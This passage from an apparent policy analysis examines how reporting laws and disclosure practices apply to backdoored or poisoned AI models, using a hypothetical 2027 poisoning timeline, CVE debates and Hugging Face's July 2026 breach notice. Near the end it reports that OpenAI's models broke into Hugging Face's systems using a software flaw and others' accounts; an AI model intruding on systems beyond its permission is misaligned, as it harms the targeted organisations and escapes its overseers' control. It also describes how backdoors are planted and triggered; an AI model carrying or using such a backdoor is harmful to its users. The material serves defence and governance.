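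SolarWinds told investors about the incident on 14 December 2020, in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). Two days later the White House activated a group to coordinate the government's response, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. SecurityWeek reported that CISA formally closed its directive only in January 2026.

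### Which event is the incident

The best argument for counting a backdoor as an incident once it is planted is that the attacker can already choose when to use it and against whom, while the victims do not know they have anything to defend against. CISA treated SolarWinds this way, and NIST's definition supports it, since altering a system without authority is enough to qualify as an incident.

Treating the placing of poison as the incident is awkward when the poison fails, because a developer could then have an incident that never changed its model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues got no backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, and later clean training can weaken a backdoor that does form. It would make more sense to count from when the backdoor forms, but that can happen partway through training and be hard to date.

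Counting a backdoor as an incident only once it is discovered has an advantage, because a developer can only contain or report what it knows about. Emails and test logs can also show when it knew. But suppose two developers train on the same poisoned pages, and only one tests its model carefully enough to find the backdoor. Under this rule, only the careful developer would have an incident on its record. The rule would also date the SolarWinds incident to December 2020, six months after the attackers had removed the backdoor from the company's systems.

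Counting a backdoor only when it is triggered separates the cases that hurt somebody from those that do not. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of Orion, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. But the XZ backdoor would not count as an incident, even though it could have given attackers access to a vast number of computers. The rule would also need an exception for testers, who have to trigger a backdoor to confirm that it works, and perhaps for users who type the trigger by accident.

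These views conflict less if rules treat the start of the incident separately from the reporting deadline. The incident can begin when the model acquires the backdoor, the deadline can run from the backdoor's discovery, and evidence that someone has used it can determine how urgent the response must be. CISA's handling of SolarWinds roughly followed this pattern.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

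Engineers can read software, so within weeks of the first odd symptoms they had extracted the XZ backdoor's code and worked out which systems it was likely to affect. They also knew that somebody had written it deliberately, because it was disguised as test files. A model's weights contain no comparable proof of intent, and some triggers exploit weaknesses that nobody planted.

It is also easier to work out who has a software backdoor than who has a backdoored model. CISA identified the malicious Orion file by its checksum, which was the same on every computer. A checksum can identify exact copies of a poisoned model too, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the checksum, even if the backdoor survives. Each downstream user who had adapted the model would have to test their own version.

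A backdoored AI model may be harder to replace than the backdoored version of XZ, whose users could return to an earlier version that did nearly the same job. A developer's previous model may be much weaker, or may have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

The use of a backdoor in a model can also be harder to detect. SolarWinds based its estimate of fewer than 100 victims on internet records showing which servers had contacted the attackers, but a model's trigger may be an ordinary phrase in a prompt. The provider of an online service might find the phrase in stored conversations, but the developer of a downloaded model usually has no such records. The date of a backdoor's first use could therefore remain unknown.

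### One backdoor, five dates

Suppose the developer from the previous section's two cases trains a model above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the events below happen in 2027. The backdoor makes the model run an attacker's commands.

- **11 January:** A stranger publishes poisoned documents on their own website.
- **8 March:** The developer's crawler collects them.
- **14 June:** The developer releases the model, both online and inside a coding tool that customers install.
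- **9 August:** The developer finds the backdoor. It withdraws the online model and releases a clean version of the tool, but some customers keep using the old one.
- **4 October:** An attacker uses the trigger to steal money and data from several of those customers. The developer finds out the same day.

None of the laws requires an incident report in January, March or June, because the developer does not know that anything is wrong. Its general security duties still apply. The table assumes that CISA's proposed rule has taken effect and that the laws are otherwise unchanged.

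| Rule | After the discovery on 9 August | After the attack on 4 October |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing, unless the deception clause applies | Nothing without an injury; if there is one, probably a report by 19 October |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing, unless the deception clause applies | Nothing without an injury; if there is one, probably a report by 7 October |
| EU AI Act, following the Code | An updated Model Report if the backdoor seriously undermines the developer's safety case | Report by 9 October, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
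| Cyber Resilience Act | Warning by 10 August, fuller report by 12 August | Warning by 5 October, fuller report by 7 October |
| NIS2 | Arguably a warning by 10 August and a report by 12 August, for the online service | Probably nothing from the developer; some customers may have to report |
| SEC | If the developer decides on 23 August that the incident is material, a filing by 27 August | A filing within four business days if the attack makes the incident material for the first time |
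| CIRCIA | Doubtful | Customers in critical infrastructure report within 72 hours if the harm is substantial |
| GDPR and US state breach laws | Nothing | Customers may have to give notice of stolen personal data |
| China | Report within four hours if the threat is serious enough | Report within four hours if the losses or threat are large enough |

California's 15-day reporting period starts on discovery of a critical safety incident, and there is no such incident until somebody is hurt. Even if the October attack injured someone, the period would start 266 days after the stranger published the documents and eight weeks after the developer found the backdoor.

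The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering both planting and use. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes two separate duties, so the developer might have to report the same backdoor twice, in August because it could run malicious code and in October because somebody had used it. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. That deadline makes little sense here because the fix came out in August, weeks before the attack.

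The developer must still report if customers keep using the old tool. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, and the Commission's July 2026 guidance confirms this. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that regulators are expected to follow it.

If the developer had found the backdoor in May, it could have retrained the model before release and would probably have owed nobody a report, unless the delay mattered to investors. Other developers whose crawlers had collected the same pages would still have needed the warning.

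A developer reporting in August would still know little about who planted the backdoor or what it could do. The SolarWinds litigation offers some reassurance. In July 2024, a judge rejected the SEC's claim that the company's first notice to investors was incomplete. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) explains that the court read the notice in the context of an unfolding investigation and criticised the SEC for relying on hindsight. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. However, SolarWinds filed its notice before the current disclosure rule existed, and another court could rule differently.

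### Learning from harmless events

If every customer had installed the clean version in August, the backdoor would have harmed nobody. Many industries collect reports of events that cause no harm, because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

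The usual model is NASA's confidential aviation reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines, it removes identifying details from reports, and the regulator mostly cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, or about 40,000 a year, so an organisation can handle large numbers of reports if it has the staff and procedures.

Aviation's success has been hard to copy. American railways got a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, since they compete fiercely and dislike sharing details of their training data. Other developers most need those details after a poisoning attempt.

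Researchers disagree about whether AI companies should have to report near misses. Dixon and Frase would require it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares jurisdictions and assesses their incident reporting partly by whether it covers near misses and warning signs. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues want reports from downstream users as well as developers, because many risks become apparent only after release. Two customers contacted SolarWinds before it knew of the backdoor, which is a good argument for including users, although their reports would have helped only if somebody had connected them.

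The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing usually suits near misses better. It warns that broad legal duties to report could make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements. The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they are the companies that would have to report. But the second warning is still serious, because if one developer told another about the poisoned documents, the second might then discover the backdoor, which would start its legal deadline.

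In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) defend reporting before harm occurs. They argue that current American state laws require developers to establish facts that the report is supposed to help officials find out, such as whether a catastrophe has become more likely. They would accept a simple initial notice, with details later, and later deadlines for less urgent events. Limiting the duty to confirmed backdoors would also largely avoid the flood of reports that the Forum fears.

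### The incentive not to look

If the reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers a backdoor, the developer can avoid it by not searching. The Cyber Resilience Act partly allows this, because manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems. Addleshaw Goddard summarises the Act's boundary for reporting as "knowledge rather than existence". However, a customer's complaint or a news story can also start the deadline, so manufacturers cannot fully control what they learn.

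A simple calculation shows when searching is worthwhile for the developer. Let p be the chance that a model has a backdoor, d the chance that a search finds it, and q the chance that somebody would otherwise use it. L is the developer's own loss if they do, R is the cost of removing and reporting the backdoor, and C is the cost of the search. Ignoring false alarms, searching pays only if

p · d · (q · L − R) > C.

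Suppose p is 1%, d is 50%, q is 2%, L is $10 billion and C is $500,000. If removing the backdoor and reporting it confidentially costs $20 million, the search has an expected benefit of $900,000, which is more than C, so it is worth doing. If a public announcement drives away customers and raises the cost to $150 million, the expected benefit falls to $250,000, which is less than C, so the search is not worth doing. These figures are invented. The formula also leaves out the customers' losses, which may be much larger than the developer's.

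Confidential reporting and protection from punishment both reduce this incentive. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to separate incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability, as aviation does, and to create independent investigators. Full immunity would go too far if the developer had ignored obvious warnings, but regulators could promise not to use the report itself as evidence and still punish poor security.

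Arnold and Llerena favour minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by testing less. For backdoors, that could mean scanning every downloaded checkpoint and keeping records of where training data came from. The requirement would need regular updates, because attackers could design backdoors to pass whatever tests it specified.

Another option is to start the deadline when the developer should have found the backdoor. American health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation would have known of it through reasonable diligence. This approach would work well where a developer ignored altered code or repeated customer complaints. It would work less well where the trigger was carefully hidden, because current methods miss so many backdoors that a court would struggle to decide when a diligent developer would have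 found one.

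## Telling users that a released model has a backdoor

A developer that finds a backdoor in a released model has to decide how to warn users, in addition to making any reports it owes the authorities. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can replace it quickly and knows who its customers are. If the developer published the weights, it cannot recall them and may not know who has them.

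### Following the warning

If the coding model from the previous section runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can move every customer to a clean version, assuming it has one. Some customers will have asked to stay on one version so that their own products behave consistently, and others will have fine-tuned the model through the developer's service, but the developer runs those versions too and can shut them down.

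Replacing a backdoored model doesn't undo what it has already done, so customers still need a warning. They may be running flawed code that it wrote, or have an intruder on their network because an agent ran a malicious command.

The developer has contact details for everyone with an account, but many of those customers sell their own products, and only they know who uses those products. If a cloud company resells the model, the developer has to ask that company to pass on the warning. If a clinic uses scheduling software that contains the model, the clinic depends on the software company to warn it, and its patients will probably hear nothing unless the clinic is told.

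A developer can search stored conversations for the trigger to find the users who need the most urgent warning. If the trigger occurs in ten requests a day, there would be about 560 such requests between the model's release on 14 June and the discovery of the backdoor on 9 August. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days could find only about 300 of them. It should therefore warn every customer and send a separate message to those it finds in the logs.

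A developer that published the weights may not know who downloaded them. Hugging Face counts downloads, but people can download most models without an account. Some developers require users to log in and share their contact details before downloading a model, which gives the developer a mailing list. The list leaves out anyone who got a copy from someone else.

Many of those people will have changed the model. They may have fine-tuned it, compressed it to run on a laptop or merged it with another model, then published the result. Hugging Face shows a family tree of related models, but it relies on uploaders to say which model they started from. Each owner has to test their own version or start again from clean weights.

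| Who needs the warning | Model served online | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers or first downloaders | The developer can contact all of them, except those who buy through a reseller | The developer can contact them only if they had to register |
| Companies that adapted the model | The developer knows them if they used its fine-tuning service | The developer can find those that published their version and declared its origin |
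| Companies with the model in a product | The developer or a reseller knows them | Mostly unknown |
| Users of those products | Only the product's maker can reach them | Only the product's maker can reach them, if it hears the warning itself |

Warnings get lost as they pass from company to company. If 80% of the companies at each step pass a warning on, it gets through four steps only 41% of the time. A developer that releases downloadable weights therefore needs to announce the backdoor publicly as well as send private messages.

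### Security advisories and CVE numbers

Software companies usually announce a flaw in a security advisory, which lists the affected versions and explains what to do. If the flaw has a CVE number, scanning software can match it against the programs a customer runs.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers do not suit most problems with AI models. NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. A trick that gets past the safety training of nearly every chatbot fails the second test. NVIDIA accepts one narrow exception, for deliberate poisoning that plants a reproducible backdoor in specific weight files.

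Even then, NVIDIA thinks checks on where a model came from are often the better remedy. Such checks make sense if an attacker has swapped the file on a download site, but less so if the developer itself trained and published the poisoned model, because that file would pass them all.

A CVE entry could identify a published checkpoint precisely, because the checkpoint is a static file. The entry would be much less useful for the model's descendants, since each one is a different file, often with a different name. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and related systems cannot describe AI flaws properly because they were built for static flaws in code, and it calls for a separate global database.

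A developer's own policy may also rule out a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) assigns them for flaws in its products that outsiders report, but generally not for problems on its own servers. It also excludes unsafe model behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules). A backdoor in a model that OpenAI serves online would therefore probably get no number. A backdoor in downloadable weights might qualify if it let an attacker run commands, though OpenAI could still exclude it as model behaviour.

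The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the CVE system, discussed a draft guide to AI flaws in October 2025. The working group that wrote it stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Existing CVE entries fit that description. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* examined about 128,000 entries and classed 1.57% as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain. About 670 entries, or 0.52% of the total, involved attacks specific to AI.

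In February 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer published an advisory about Flair, a library for processing text. Flair loaded model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. The advisory has a CVE number, but it covers a flaw in the code that loads models, not anything a model has learned.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has published notes about weaknesses in models' learned behaviour. In 2020 it warned that attackers can make classifiers trained by the standard method misjudge their inputs, and in 2025 it described jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. Nobody had planted these weaknesses, and they affected many models. Advisories about a backdoor that somebody trained into one model are much harder to find, probably because hardly any such attacks have come to light.

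### Hosting sites, signatures and inventories

A hosting site can put a warning on a model's page or block further downloads. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. Hugging Face later disabled the model. Mithril's upload was a demonstration, but Hugging Face's response shows that a site can act on what a model has learned, even if the files contain no malicious code.

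Sites do not remove every dangerous model they know about. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but still hosted many others whose safety training people had removed. In July, more than 6,500 models had labels indicating this. Their uploaders advertised the change, but someone who uploads a model derived from a backdoored one may not know about the backdoor.

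Deleting the model's page can also backfire. People who already have the model lose the most obvious place to look for a warning, and people who want it may download a copy from somewhere else. It would be better to block the files and leave the page up with an explanation and a link to a clean version.

The page should also list the checksums of the bad files, so that anyone with an exact copy can recognise it. An attacker could send out a fake warning with a poisoned "replacement", and a cryptographic signature lets users check that the new model comes from the developer. A signature cannot show that a model is free of backdoors. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models, and NVIDIA signs models in its own catalogue. But signing protects only people whose software checks the signature, and many programs load weights without checking it.

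Companies also need to know which of their products contain the model. Many keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a program, and the two main formats for these inventories now have fields for models and datasets. With a complete inventory, a company could search for the poisoned model by name. If the inventory also listed training data, the company could find other models trained on the same poisoned dataset.

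Matching a flaw to the products that contain it is still hard even for ordinary software. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers, which also cause false alarms. Olandt recommended adding package URLs, a standard way to name software components, to the inventories. Package URLs can already identify the exact version of a model on Hugging Face, but they don't help if the company that fine-tuned a model never recorded which model it started from.

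### What the law requires developers to tell users

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes the most direct duty to warn users. Article 14(8) requires a manufacturer that learns of a severe incident or an exploited vulnerability to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and to tell them about any protective steps they need to take. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team can warn users itself. The team can also inform the public, or require the manufacturer to do so, if that is necessary to limit an incident.

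Addleshaw Goddard describes the duty as informing affected users according to their risk, which does not automatically mean a public announcement. This works for a coding tool whose users have accounts, but if people can install the tool anonymously, a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

A dormant backdoor may not trigger the duty to notify users. According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a backdoor that the manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits it is not an exploited vulnerability. The manufacturer then owes users a notice only if the backdoor counts as a severe incident. As with reports to the authorities, that is easier to argue when an engineer sabotaged the model than when a stranger poisoned a web page used in training. This will matter less from December 2027, because manufacturers will then have to publish information about flaws they have fixed and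 send users an advisory with each security update.

Models that developers give away are mostly outside these rules. The Act covers free and open-source software only if somebody supplies it commercially, and a site does not become a supplier just by hosting it. A company or foundation that supports free software for commercial use can be a "steward", which has lighter duties and must warn users only about severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developing the software. It is unclear whether weights published without the training data and code count as open-source software.

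A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is a manufacturer, so it owes its own users any notice the Act requires. Once the remaining rules apply, it will also have to report flaws it finds to whoever maintains the model. Addleshaw Goddard notes exceptions where the maintainer already knows or the model no longer has one. The company could therefore have to tell the developer about a backdoor, even though a developer that gave the model away might have no duty under the Act to tell the company.

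The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. Documentation that left out a known backdoor would hardly meet that standard. But the article sets no deadline for a warning, does not require developers to warn the public, and exempts most free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 20 will require providers to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks them and to tell the organisations that use it.

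The NIS2 directive may cover a model served online if the service counts as cloud computing. It requires providers to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to disrupt the service. If a significant threat may affect customers, providers must also tell them how they can respond. The second duty fits a backdoor better because a service with a backdoored model usually keeps running.

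Under EU rules on digital content, a company that sells software or an online service to consumers must supply the security updates the product needs and tell consumers about them. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff wrote in 2022 that failing to disclose a breach can itself be an unfair or deceptive practice. The same reasoning could apply to a company that keeps selling a model as secure after finding a backdoor in it.

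Product liability law gives developers an incentive to warn users, because developers may have to pay for harm that a warning or an update would have prevented. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. Injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide security updates. However, only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive excludes free software supplied outside a business.

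American courts vary, but many recognise a duty to warn about dangers that a seller discovers after the sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, makes that duty depend partly on whether the seller can identify the people at risk and reach them with a useful warning. A developer that registered its downloaders could therefore be more likely to owe them a warning than one that let everyone download anonymously. The law is also unsettled on whether model weights are a "product".

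### What contracts promise

Contracts usually add little to a company's duty to tell users about a backdoor. Standard terms for online models tend to offer the service "as is" and limit the company's liability. Business customers often negotiate a promise to notify them of breaches involving their personal data, but that promise would not cover a backdoor that exposed no such data. A customer that wants to hear about backdoors should ask for a separate promise, with a deadline and a named contact.

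Common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 disclaim all warranties and contain no terms about warning users later. The licence for the first public version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, included a request that users make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. This gives users a reason to switch to a new version, but only if they hear about it.

### Hugging Face's notice of July 2026

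OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 9 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The notice is a useful example because an intruder on a hosting site could in principle replace the models that other people download.

The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also made the stronger claim that it had verified that its own published software was clean. The company did not explain in the notice how staff checked the models. They might have compared every stored file with an earlier checksum, or only found nothing suspicious in the logs, which would be much weaker evidence. Neither check would reveal a backdoor that was already in a model when its developer uploaded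 it.

Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and promised to contact affected parties directly "as required". That wording would allow the company to contact only those it is legally required to tell. The company advised everyone else to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and gave an email address for questions. One reader asked for a feed of future security notices.

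| | Hugging Face's notice | A notice about a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What is affected | Internal datasets and credentials | Exact model versions, with checksums, dates and known descendants |
| What the attacker could do | Run code and move between internal systems | What the backdoor makes the model do, and whether anyone has used it |
| Basis for the findings | More than 17,000 logged actions; no method given for the models | Which tests the developer ran, and what they could have missed |
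| What remains unknown | Who was behind the AI agents, and whether customer data was affected | Who planted it, and whether it survives fine-tuning |
| What users should do | Replace tokens and check accounts | Switch to a signed clean version, review earlier output and retest adapted models |
| Who gets a direct message | Affected parties, "as required" | Customers, registered downloaders and owners of known descendants |

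The notice was useful even though Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that the company later quietly corrected its account to make clear that the attack had not compromised another firm, Modal. Such corrections are normal in an investigation, but a backdoor notice should list and date them because users may already have acted on the earlier version.

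OpenAI also withheld some details. On 21 July it disclosed that its models had used an unknown flaw in another company's software, but did not name the product. A week later, having already told the vendor, OpenAI (2026) named the product as Artifactory. It also reported that the models had used four accounts on other services during the attack. It did not say publicly whose accounts they were, but said it was notifying the services' owners directly.

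### Whether to publish the trigger

Users who know the trigger can test a model they have fine-tuned, search old conversations for signs of an attack, and block requests that contain the trigger. But attackers who learn it can use it against every copy that hasn't been replaced.

For a model served online, the conflict lasts only until the developer has replaced every version. The trigger then no longer works, and publishing it lets customers search their own records for it. Before publishing it, the developer should check that no copies are running elsewhere, for example on a reseller's servers or inside an installed tool.

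Published weights never reach that point, because some copies will stay in use indefinitely. A rough calculation shows what matters. Let N be the number of copies in use, a the daily chance that somebody attacks a given copy, and T the number of days it takes for users to replace half of the remaining copies. As long as only a small share of copies is attacked, the expected number of attacks is about

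N · a · T / ln 2.

Suppose users are running 10,000 copies of the model and take 14 days to replace half of them. While the trigger is unpublished, only the original attacker can use the backdoor, and 0.05% of the remaining copies are attacked each day. That gives about 100 attacks in total. Now suppose publishing the trigger makes users replace copies twice as fast, but other attackers join in and the daily rate rises to 0.5%. The total is then about 500. These numbers are invented, but publication reduces the total only if it speeds up replacement by a larger factor than it raises the daily attack rate.

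The case for publishing the trigger is stronger if many attackers already know it or outsiders can easily work it out. Publishing it then adds little to the danger, and users need it to block attacks immediately. Once a developer announces that a particular model has a backdoor, anyone can download the weights and run a tool like Microsoft's scanner on them, so keeping the trigger secret may only delay its discovery.

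A developer could publish a checksum of the trigger phrase to let users search for it without revealing it. Users would compute checksums of phrases in their logs and look for a match. This is safe only if the phrase is hard to guess. An attacker who can try 10 billion phrases a second would need about 100,000 years to try every sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, but a quarter of a second to try every pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A checksum would not work at all if the trigger is an idea, or if it works in several forms.

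Security researchers have long argued over how much time to give a company before publishing a flaw. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days and Google's Project Zero 90, mainly so the company can write a fix. But during the wait, users unknowingly keep running the flawed product, large customers may get a private warning that small ones do not, and the company may use the time to protect its reputation. A developer that has to repeat pretraining to remove a backdoor could need months, which is far too long to leave people using a model that lets an attacker control their computers.

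The EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows disclosure in stages. Response teams can delay passing a report to other countries in exceptional cases, and they must share details of an unfixed flaw only with those who need them. Manufacturers will be able to postpone publishing details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the update. That rule works well for software that updates itself. Users of published weights have that chance as soon as a clean version appears, but many will not take it.

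The best compromise is to announce the backdoor publicly but share the trigger privately. The developer should make the announcement as soon as it has confirmed the backdoor, even if its only advice is to stop using the model. It can give the trigger to hosting sites and to companies that have adapted the model, and offer to test other people's versions for them. The developer should publish the trigger if somebody else publishes it or attackers start using the backdoor widely, because by then secrecy mainly keeps the trigger from people who need it to defend themselves.
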